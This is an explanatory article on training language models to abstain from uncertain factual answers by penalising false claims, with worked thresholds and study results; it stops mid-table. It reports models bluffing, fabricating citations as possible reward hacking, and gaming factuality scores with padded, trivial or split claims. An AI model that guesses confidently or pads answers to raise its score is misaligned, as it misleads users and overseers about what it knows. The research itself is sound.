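# Utility functions that penalise false claims: training language models to abstain from uncertain factual answers

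## Why would training charge a model for false claims?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce fluent statements that are false. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Adam Kalai, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. One way to reduce hallucinations is to change the utility function, which is the score that training maximises. The score is based on the claims in a response, where a claim is one checkable statement, such as a date of birth or the title of a book. It adds 1 for every true claim, subtracts a penalty λ for every false claim and gives 0 for an abstention such as "I don't know".

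In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots abstained. One right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television trade body. The table shows the scores for three possible responses, first under the usual grading, which gives credit only for right answers, and then with a penalty of 3 for wrong ones.

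| Response | Right-or-nothing | Penalised, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Production Guild of Great Britain" | 1 | 1 |
| "Perfect Guard Group Buy" | 0 | −3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Right-or-nothing grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of success. If a wrong answer instead loses λ = 3 points, the average score of a guess becomes p − 3(1 − p). At p = 0.1 that is −2.6, so abstaining is better. Guessing is better only when p is above 0.75, a cut-off that depends on λ alone.

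Even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making under right-or-nothing grading. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns 0.003 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the same guess loses 0.99 points on average.

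Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that some response has a higher expected score than abstaining if the grader awards only 0 or 1, every abstention gets 0, and at least one of finitely many possible responses is right. Whatever the test-taker believes about which responses are right, their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero and therefore an expected score above zero.

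### How training and benchmarks reward guessing

Developers first pretrain a language model by fitting it to a very large body of text. In post-training, they then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that guessing originates in pretraining and then persists because of evaluation.

Their pretraining argument turns a language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. Mix real text and random errors in equal parts, and label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts. Write err for the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv for the share of the mixture that this classifier labels wrongly. Kalai and colleagues then show that

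err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when falsehoods far outnumber truths, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and their total probability in real text. It is a weak measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. (When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.) Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the classification error, which is unavoidable for arbitrary facts missing from the data. In a stylised setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the bound implies that the pretrained model should state false birthdays at least 20% of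 the time.

The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false claims, but it would fit the text very poorly, and pretraining measures only fit. But the bound applies only to pretrained models, so post-training could in principle remove the false claims.

Kalai and colleagues attribute this failure to the tests that developers care about. In their account, language models are always taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers, so, like students, they leave few blanks. They reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives an unhelpful answer 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6, so it too may favour bluffing. Developers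 choose data, architectures and algorithms partly based on these scores. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala (2025) locates the problem in post-training itself, which penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

A pair of OpenAI models shows how much the choice of score matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues measured these results:

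| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When it did answer, it was right only 21% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 on average and o4-mini scores −0.56. Both scores are below 0, which a model would get by declining every question, so even GPT-5-mini answered too often for that penalty.

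The same experiment shows how many right answers GPT-5-mini misses by being cautious. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit, the model answered nearly every question. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points, enough to overtake o4-mini, but its wrong answers rose by 55.9 points. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, yet the change is an improvement when measured by accuracy alone.

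These figures show which behaviour a score favours, but not whether scoring caused it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) partly answers that question. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and others post-trained. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about which citations were real. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations, and an evaluator that counted sources without checking them would favour the same output.

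But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting data, that the rise would be concentrated in the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model that does what users ask will supply more citations when asked for them. He concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, because the study did not change the reward during training.

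### An objection from architecture

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation and attribute false claims to the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A transformer must always produce a next word, they argue, and has no internal means of abstaining. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in the training text, so a low probability means that the pattern is rare, not that the model has recognised a gap in its knowledge. On this view, a learned "I don't know" is also just a pattern of words, produced when the context resembles training examples that ended that way. They argue that rewards can change the style of the output but cannot give the model any way to tell what is true. They propose an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares a proposed answer with a structured store of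 facts and forces an abstention if the answer fails the check. They report that it abstained with perfect precision.

Kalai and colleagues agree that next-word prediction produces false statements, and their bound applies to transformers and to any other design. They also don't need a penalty to supply facts that the model lacks, which no penalty can do. The dispute is about whether a model can learn to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. For that it needs only an internal signal that correlates with being right, whether or not the signal counts as knowledge. The SimpleQA results suggest that GPT-5-mini has such a signal. Of the answers it volunteered, 43% were right, compared with roughly 9% of those it added when the instructions discouraged abstaining. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model cannot tell when to decline, though the signal could still be poor.

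Kalai and colleagues had already argued that hallucinations are avoidable in principle, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and output "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the paper, also says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The database example does little to settle the disagreement between the two camps, because it looks more like the Licensing Oracle than a trained language model.

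### From exam marking to language models

Penalising errors is much older than language models. Some exams subtract marks for wrong answers to encourage students to leave a question blank rather than guess blindly. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for a blank. For example, a right answer might earn 1, a blank 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3, the scores in the penalised column of the PGGB table.

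In engineering, the idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, weighted the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty. As an alternative, he minimised errors at a fixed rate of rejected characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other under the best possible rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states that rule in terms of penalties, which is to reject an input when the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a rejection, the machine should reject any character it has more than a 25% chance of misreading.

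Chow's rule needs a probability for each possible class. A classifier can estimate these probabilities, and an engineer then applies the rule outside the model. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes. It can word the same fact in many ways, an abstention is also text, and one answer may contain dozens of claims. So researchers have tried to train the rule into the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites two examples: *R-Tuning* (2024) by Zhang and colleagues, on instructing models to say "I don't know", and *TruthRL* (2026) by Wei and colleagues, on rewarding truthfulness.

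### Three ways to train the behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-word training on example answers, which the model learns to imitate. To teach abstention, a developer can collect questions that the model gets wrong and pair them with "I don't know". The penalty for false claims affects this training only if the developer uses it to decide which questions get that answer.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each pair shows which response is better but not by how much. For a question with a single answer, a correct answer ranks above "I don't know", which ranks above a wrong answer, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. With longer answers, changing λ can reverse the order. An answer with five true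 claims and one false one scores 4 at λ = 1 and 2 at λ = 3, while an answer with three true claims and no false ones scores 3 in both cases.

Reinforcement learning uses the score directly, so nobody has to measure the model's confidence. The model writes several responses to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. If the model is right one time in ten on some kind of question, answering averages a score of −2.6 at λ = 3, and training on many such questions should shift the model towards abstaining.

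Pushed hard enough, a model may drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers usually hold it near its starting point by subtracting a second term, so that training maximises

average utility − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model at the start. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that π generates for a prompt. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that were improbable at the start. The number β sets how strongly the KL term keeps π close to π₀. DPO also keeps the model close to its starting point, because it measures each response's probability relative to the starting model's. If the starting model almost never outputs "I don't know", learning to abstain brings a large KL penalty.

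### Missing knowledge and questions without an answer

Some wrong answers are better fixed by giving the model a better method than by making it more cautious. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" although the prompt contained the whole word. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Other questions have no answer. Naboulsi wrote some that ask for publications or court cases that do not exist, and searched four databases to confirm this. Any citation in reply is false, so p is 0 and any penalty above zero makes abstention the best response. A model might also learn to spot such questions from their wording, without estimating its own chance of being right.

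His "obscure-but-real" questions ask instead for works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations, which a model may or may not have retained from its training text. Here p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and abstaining may withhold a right answer. The size of λ matters only for questions like these, where the answer exists but the model may lack it, and these are the cases penalised training is meant to address.

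## How sure must a model be before answering pays?

Suppose a question has one correct answer, and the model's best candidate has a probability q of being that answer. If the model gives the candidate, it scores 1 with probability q and −λ with probability 1 − q. Its average score is therefore

q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−λ) = q − λ(1 − q).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when q − λ(1 − q) is above zero, or q > λ(1 − q). Collecting the terms in q gives (1 + λ)q > λ, and dividing by 1 + λ gives the rule:

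answer if q > t, where t = λ/(1 + λ).

Answering and abstaining are equally good when q equals the confidence threshold t. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the same threshold to train models that decline hard problems.

The step q > λ(1 − q) also lets us read the penalty λ as odds, the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. At λ = 4, four right answers cancel one wrong one, so a model that is right four times in five scores zero on average. The penalty for a desired threshold t is λ = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the value in their 2026 paper.

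| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Average score for answering at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.952 | −1.1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | −9.1 |

As the penalty λ grows, the threshold rises quickly at first and then slowly. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increases the threshold by 0.5, while raising it from 20 to 100 adds less than 0.04. The threshold never reaches 1, so a model that is certain of an answer should give it however large the penalty is.

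The penalty affects whether the model should answer, but not which answer it should give. The average score for answering, (1 + λ)q − λ, increases with q for every λ, so if the model answers, it should give the candidate most likely to be right.

A wrong decision about whether to answer loses more points the further the model's chance of being correct, q, is from the threshold, t. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that answering when the model should abstain, or the reverse, loses (1 + λ) · |q − t| on average. At λ = 9, answering at q = 0.85 loses 0.5 points, and so does abstaining at q = 0.95. When the penalty is high, overconfidence can do much more damage than excessive caution. At λ = 9, answering a question that the model is certain to get wrong loses 9 points, while declining one that it is certain to get right loses 1.

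### Rewards on other scales

Many papers use a three-way reward with values other than 1, 0 and −λ. Let a right answer earn a, an abstention b and a wrong answer w, with a > b > w. Answering is better when qa + (1 − q)w > b, which gives

t = (b − w)/(a − w), and λ = (b − w)/(a − b).

Both formulas contain only differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't change the result. Neither does multiplying all three by the same positive number, because it cancels. Adding a constant is harmless here because every question gets exactly one response. In a long answer, adding a positive constant to the reward for each claim would encourage the model to make more claims.

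*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each reward leaves 1, 0 and −2, so λ is 2 and the threshold is two-thirds. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which attempts to reproduce KnowRL's results, reaches the same threshold by comparing 3q − 1, the average reward for an attempt, with 1 for a refusal.

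The full KnowRL reward has two more terms. One adds 1 for a correctly formatted response and subtracts 1 otherwise, which doesn't affect the decision to answer if the model can format both answers and refusals correctly. The other adds the share of statements in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, a number between 0 and 1. If that share averages 0.3 higher when the model answers than when it refuses, the threshold falls from 0.667 to 0.567. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* instead describes this term as applying only to wrong answers. A wrong answer with fully supported reasoning would then earn 0 instead of −1, and the threshold would be 0.5 if all wrong answers had fully supported reasoning.

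Other researchers fix the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and vary the reward r for abstaining. The general formula then gives

t = (1 + r)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried values of r from −0.95 to 0.3, which correspond to thresholds from 0.025 to 0.65. A negative r still favours abstention over a sufficiently doubtful answer, because a wrong answer scores even lower. One of their datasets consists of four-option medical questions, on which a blind guess has a 0.25 chance of being right. That equals the threshold at r = −0.5, so abstaining can never score higher on average than guessing. At that setting, neither of the two models trained by reinforcement learning alone declined any of these questions.

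The simplest scale to read gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, like partial credit on an exam. Kalai and colleagues use it in their 2026 experiments because the abstention reward is itself the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards of 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer. These are the standard rewards multiplied by 1 − t, which keeps the penalty below 1 even when the threshold is close to 1.

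| Right / abstain / wrong | Used or studied by | Threshold t | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / −λ | Mohamadi and colleagues | λ/(1 + λ) | λ |
| 2 / 1 / −1 | Ren and colleagues | 2/3 | 2 |
| 1 / r / −1 | Jha and colleagues | (1 + r)/2 | (1 + r)/(1 − r) |
| 1 / t / 0 | Kalai and colleagues | t | t/(1 − t) |
| 1 − t / 0 / −t | He and colleagues | t | t/(1 − t) |

Two equivalent scales lead to the same best decision, but they can still train a model differently because some training algorithms respond to the size of the rewards.

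### Setting the penalty from real costs

Mohamadi and colleagues treat λ as the cost of errors in a particular field, and suggest 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Those penalties require confidence above 50% and 99%. A developer who can estimate the costs can calculate the penalty directly. Let a right answer be worth V, a wrong answer cost C and an abstention cost A, all in the same unit. Answering is better when qV − (1 − q)C > −A, or

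q > (C − A)/(V + C).

The equivalent penalty is λ = (C − A)/(V + A), where C is the loss from a wrong answer, V is the value of a right answer, and A is the loss from abstaining. It reduces to C/V only when A = 0.

For example, suppose a right answer saves a user 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 60, and an abstention wastes 5 because the user has to start again elsewhere. The threshold is 55/70, or about 0.79, and λ is about 3.7. A developer who ignored the 5 minutes lost by abstaining would set λ to 6 and the threshold to 0.86, and the model would abstain too often. If abstaining wasted as much time as a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

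Abstaining can also be useful. Mohamadi and colleagues pass declined questions to another model, and suggest that a human expert could take them instead. If handing over the question saves the user 8 minutes overall, A becomes −8 and the threshold rises to 68/70, or about 0.97. The model should then answer only when it is almost certain, because handing over the question is nearly as good as answering it correctly.

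The harm from an error also depends on how easily the user can catch it. Mohamadi and colleagues note that checking an answer takes milliseconds for trivia but can take hours for a formal proof. Suppose the user spends k minutes checking each answer and catches every error. A right answer then saves V − k minutes, while a wrong one loses k + A, since the user still has to look elsewhere. Answering is worthwhile when q exceeds k/(V + A), which in the example is 0.2 for a 3-minute check and 0.8 for a 12-minute check.

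A single λ also penalises all errors equally, however harmful they are. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the load limit of a lift, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student. A penalty averaged over these cases would make the model too cautious about acronyms and not cautious enough about lifts. In the 2025 preprint, they conclude that basing penalties on real harms is impractical for general benchmarks, because the harms depend on the question, the application and the users.

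### The best choices on 100 questions

Consider a model facing 100 questions. Its answer would have a 0.95 chance of being right on 40 of them, 0.7 on another 30 and 0.3 on the last 30. If it answered everything, it would expect to get 38 + 21 + 9 = 68 right and 32 wrong. Applying the threshold at four penalties gives these results:

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Groups answered | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy |
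|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.7 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.95 only | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.952 | none | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined |

Conditional accuracy is the share of answered questions that the model gets right. It rises with the penalty λ, but the number of right answers falls. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes 21 wrong answers and 9 right ones. Raising it from 1 to 4 removes another 9 wrong answers but also 21 right ones, which is worthwhile only if errors do enough harm.

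At λ = 20, the model declines to answer even the group of 40 questions it gets right 95% of the time. Answering them would give 38 right answers and 2 wrong ones, for a score of 38 − 2 × 20 = −2, whereas abstaining scores 0.

The best policy for choosing which questions to answer depends on the penalty. The next table shows the scores of the first three policies under three penalties, where the score is the number of right answers minus λ times the number of wrong answers.

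| Policy | Scored at λ = 0 | Scored at λ = 1 | Scored at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything (best for λ = 0) | **68** | 36 | −60 |
| Answer the 0.95 and 0.7 groups (best for λ = 1) | 59 | **48** | 15 |
| Answer only the 0.95 group (best for λ = 4) | 38 | 36 | **30** |

Each policy scores highest at the penalty it was designed for. At λ = 4, for example, the 0.95 group adds 30 points, the 0.7 group loses 15 and the 0.3 group loses 75, so answering every question scores −60, far worse than answering none.

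Mohamadi and colleagues made a similar comparison by training copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small openly available model, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They trained each copy with a different penalty for errors, between 0 and 20, and scored every copy under every penalty. The copy trained without a penalty did best when errors were not penalised, averaging 0.837 per puzzle, but its average fell to −2.36 under a penalty of 20, where the copy trained at λ = 10 averaged 0.559. The best copy usually had a training penalty at or near the one used for scoring. The copy trained at λ = 20 had learned to decline every puzzle, so it scored worse than the λ = 10 copy even under its own penalty. Unlike in the 100-question example, declining everything was a failure of training here, because the same starting model could have been trained to get a positive score.

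The same arithmetic also ranks existing models. In the SimpleQA results described earlier, o4-mini gave about 12 more wrong answers than GPT-5-mini for each additional right one, so it scores higher only if λ is below about 0.08. If the penalty for an error is even a tenth of the reward for a right answer, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

In the 100-question example, the model's behaviour changes in steps. It stops answering a group of questions when the penalty λ exceeds q/(1 − q), which is 0.43 for the 0.3 group, 2.33 for the 0.7 group and 19 for the 0.95 group. Raising the penalty from 3 to 18 therefore changes nothing, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the penalty has no effect. Raising it further to 20 makes the model abstain from every question.

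Real questions have many different values of q, which makes the steps smaller, but coarse confidence estimates can make them large again. He and colleagues evaluated a model trained to report its confidence with each answer and found that it used only multiples of 0.1. If a program applied the threshold to those numbers, it would select the same answers for every penalty above 4 and up to 9.

### Why accuracy should exceed the threshold

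A model that follows the rule answers only questions with q above t. Its expected conditional accuracy is the average q of those questions, and an average of numbers above t must also be above t. He and colleagues write this as

Pr(right | answered) = E[q | q > t] ≥ t,

where E[q | q > t] is the average of q over the answered questions. The threshold is a minimum, not a prediction. In the example, λ = 1 sets it at 50%, but conditional accuracy is 84% because none of the answered questions is close to the threshold.

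A model can reach the minimum accuracy without following the rule. If it answered all 100 questions, it would be right 68% of the time, which is above the 50% threshold for λ = 1. But 30 of those questions have only a 0.3 chance of being answered correctly, so it would score 36 instead of the 48 it would get by declining them. A model that answered only its ten safest questions would also exceed the threshold, even though it declined dozens of questions worth answering.

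He and colleagues stress that the guarantee is idealised. It assumes first that q is the true probability of being right. Suppose the model is overconfident and estimates the 0.3 group's chance of being right at 0.85. At λ = 4 it answers both that group and the 0.95 group, getting 47 right and 23 wrong. Conditional accuracy falls to 67%, below the 80% threshold, and the score falls from 30 to −45.

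The model doesn't need to know its exact chance of being right on each question. If it is calibrated at every level of confidence, its conditional accuracy will still exceed t on average. But calibration alone does not ensure a good score. A model with a confidence of 0.68 on all 100 questions is perfectly calibrated, since it would get 68 right. At λ = 4 it declines every question and scores 0, whereas a model that can tell the three groups apart scores 30.

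The guarantee also assumes that the model acts on its confidence. A model that did so with a true q would never average below 0, because it would abstain whenever answering had a negative value. Yet when Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how SimpleQA questions would be scored, all four scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but a model could also score below 0 because it answers despite its doubts.

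Wang and colleagues provide a way to separate these explanations. They stated the penalty in the prompt and collected both a decision and a confidence estimate from ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. They then replaced the models' decisions with those the threshold rule would make from the stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The models' decisions had therefore not made full use of the information in their confidence estimates. But all ten scores stayed below 0, which suggests that the estimates were also too high. Wang and colleagues caution that a stated confidence may differ from whatever internal signal the model uses to decide.

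In training, the grader must also be accurate. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model used as the grader may mark a bluff as correct, which encourages guessing. Marking right answers as wrong can be worse when the penalty is high. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers and λ = 20, a model that is always right would average 0.95 − 20 × 0.05 = −0.05 per answer, so it would score higher by declining every question.

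## Which claims belong in a long answer?

A short biography may contain a dozen claims, and a model can be nearly certain of some while guessing at others. Marking the whole text right or wrong would hide that difference. In *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024) score each claim separately. A program splits the answer into claims, and a judge (in their tests, a larger language model with access to Wikipedia) decides whether each is true. The utility of the answer is the number of true claims minus λ times the number of false ones.

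### Why average accuracy is a poor score

Researchers often rank long answers by average accuracy, the share of their claims that are true. FActScore, a widely used metric for biographies, calculates this share by checking claims against Wikipedia. Piché and colleagues object that an answer consisting of one true claim scores the same as an answer consisting of 1,000 true claims. Average accuracy can rank answers of the same length, but it doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. It also has no natural value for an abstention, which contains no claims.

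A model trained to maximise average accuracy should give only the claim most likely to be true. If that claim has a 0.98 chance of being true and the next has 0.96, adding the second lowers the expected average to 0.97, even though the reader would almost certainly learn another true fact.

The utility does depend on length. If an answer has N claims and a share a of them is true, it scores

N · a − λ · N · (1 − a) = N(1 + λ)(a − t), where t = λ/(1 + λ).

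At a given accuracy, making an answer longer raises its score if the accuracy is above t and lowers it if the accuracy is below t. At λ = 1, an answer with 20 claims and 80% accuracy scores 12, while an answer with four claims, all correct, scores 4. At λ = 4, the long answer scores 0 and the short one still scores 4.

Developers can use this formula to choose λ. Piché and colleagues pick a target accuracy, t, at which an answer should score the same as an abstention. Setting the score to zero at t gives λ = t/(1 − t), the same relation as for a single answer. A developer who thinks an answer is only just worth giving when 80% of its claims are true would therefore set λ to 4.

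### The inclusion rule

Suppose the model is considering a claim that has probability p of being true. Including it changes the expected utility by

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)(p − t).

The expected utility of the whole answer is the sum of these terms, one for each claim. Each term depends only on its own claim's probability, so a claim belongs in the answer exactly when that probability exceeds t.

The rule applies whether or not errors are independent. In a biography they often aren't, for example when a model confuses two people with the same name and gets most of the details wrong. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being true, and λ = 4. If the claims are always all true or all false, the answer scores 10 nine times in ten and −40 one time in ten, so its expected utility is 5. If the errors are independent, the expected utility is also 5, but a score of −40 almost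 never occurs. A developer who considers one biography full of errors worse than the same number of errors spread over many biographies would need a different utility function.

A low penalty can reward a model for including claims that contradict each other. If a model gives 1874 and 1875 a probability of 0.45 each as someone's year of birth, then at λ = 0.5 stating either year adds 0.175 to the expected score, and stating both adds 0.35. At λ = 1 or more, a claim raises the expected score only if its probability is above 0.5, which cannot be true of two incompatible claims at once.

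The table below applies the rule to six claims a model might make about an invented botanist. Its last two columns show what each claim adds to the expected utility.

| Claim | Probability | Adds at λ = 1 | Adds at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| She was Scottish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| She specialised in mosses | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| She taught in Edinburgh | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
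| Her main book appeared in 1911 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| She died in Lisbon | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| **All six claims** | | **1.66** | **−4.85** |
| **Only claims above t** | | **2.46** | **1.40** |

At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the model should keep the first four claims. At λ = 4 the threshold is 0.8, so it should keep only her profession and nationality. If biographies were scored by average accuracy, the best one would state only that she was a botanist.

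### Keeping or withholding a whole draft

Sometimes a model must either give a finished draft whole or abstain. The draft's expected utility is N(1 + λ)(p̄ − t), where p̄ is the average probability of its N claims. The draft is worth giving if p̄ exceeds t, even if some of its claims have probabilities below t.

The six claims about the botanist have an average probability of 0.64 of being correct. If the model must either give the whole draft or abstain, at λ = 1 it should give the draft, which scores 1.66, although removing the last two claims would add 0.8. At λ = 4 it should abstain and score 0, although the two safest claims alone would score 1.4. Reliable claims can also raise the average enough for doubtful ones to be included. A draft with the first four claims averages 0.81, so at λ = 4 it is just worth giving, with a score of 0.15, but the claims about mosses and Edinburgh lower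 that score by 1.25.

Piché and colleagues use both kinds of decision. Their search procedure puts claims above t into the prompt for the next draft, and it ranks the finished drafts against an abstention worth 0.

Deleting doubtful claims from a long answer can score much higher than choosing whether to return or withhold the whole answer. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, had GPT-5.4 answer 2,280 prompts from LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long factual answers, which produced 11,705 claims. They awarded 1 for a claim that the evidence supported, −1 for an unsupported claim and 0 for a deleted one. Keeping every claim scored 0.846 per claim, and deleting doubtful claims raised this to 0.902. A policy that either returned the whole draft or withheld it scored only 0.607.

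That last score makes deciding draft by draft look worse than it is. The withheld drafts contained 4,340 claims, and the reported precision figures imply that about 82% of them were supported. With a penalty of 1, a draft needs only 50% accuracy to be worth giving, so the policy withheld many drafts that would have earned points.

### Vague, trivial and divided claims

The utility function rewards every true claim equally, however informative it is. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the claim that the botanist was born in 1874, and 0.95 to the claim that she was born in the 1870s. At λ = 1, stating the exact year adds 0.1 to the expected utility and stating the decade adds 0.9. At λ = 4, the year lowers the expected utility by 1.25, while the decade still adds 0.75.

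A careful writer might also prefer the decade at these probabilities, but the utility would still favour it if the year had a 0.94 chance of being right. Anyone born in 1874 was born in the 1870s, so the decade is at least as likely to be right as the year, and a claim's expected score depends only on that probability. By the same reasoning, "born in the nineteenth century" has an expected score at least as high as the decade's.

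A model with enough space can avoid this choice by making both claims. "Born in the 1870s, probably in 1874" adds 1.0 at λ = 1 if the program counts two claims and ignores the word "probably". The incentive to be vague is therefore strongest when space is short, as in the experiments of Piché and colleagues, who asked for at most four sentences. It is also strong when the program counts overlapping claims only once.

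If the program does count overlapping claims, a model can raise its score by dividing one fact into several. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, use the example of Michael Collins, who was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. A program could extract four claims from that sentence:

- he was a pilot;
- he was a command module pilot;
- he held that role on Apollo 11;
- he held it on Apollo 11 in 1969.

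The sentence then scores 4 instead of 1. Splitting the sentence also reduces the penalty for a mistake. If it gave the year as 1968, it would score −1 at λ = 1 as a single claim, but 2 as three true claims and a false one. Splitting a fact raises the expected score only if the pieces are likely enough to be true, since each piece with a probability below t lowers it.

Trivial claims earn points even more easily. Jiang and colleagues note that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can achieve perfect average accuracy. Under the utility of Piché and colleagues, the same biography would score 10 unless the program removed the repetitions. Unlike average accuracy, this utility has no upper limit, so a model could keep raising its score by adding obvious statements until it ran out of space.

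Jiang and colleagues tested how far padding can inflate average accuracy by training Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims. They also falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added padding. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals.

Their remedy, CORE, selects claims before the fact-checker checks them. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the estimated probability of the claim given only obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person. An obvious claim has a P near 1 and a weight near 0. CORE then looks for the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. From the four claims about Collins it would choose the most detailed one, so if the year were wrong, the answer would get no points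 for the fragments that were true. The table shows average accuracy on Mistral's biographies with and without CORE.

| Type of biography | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
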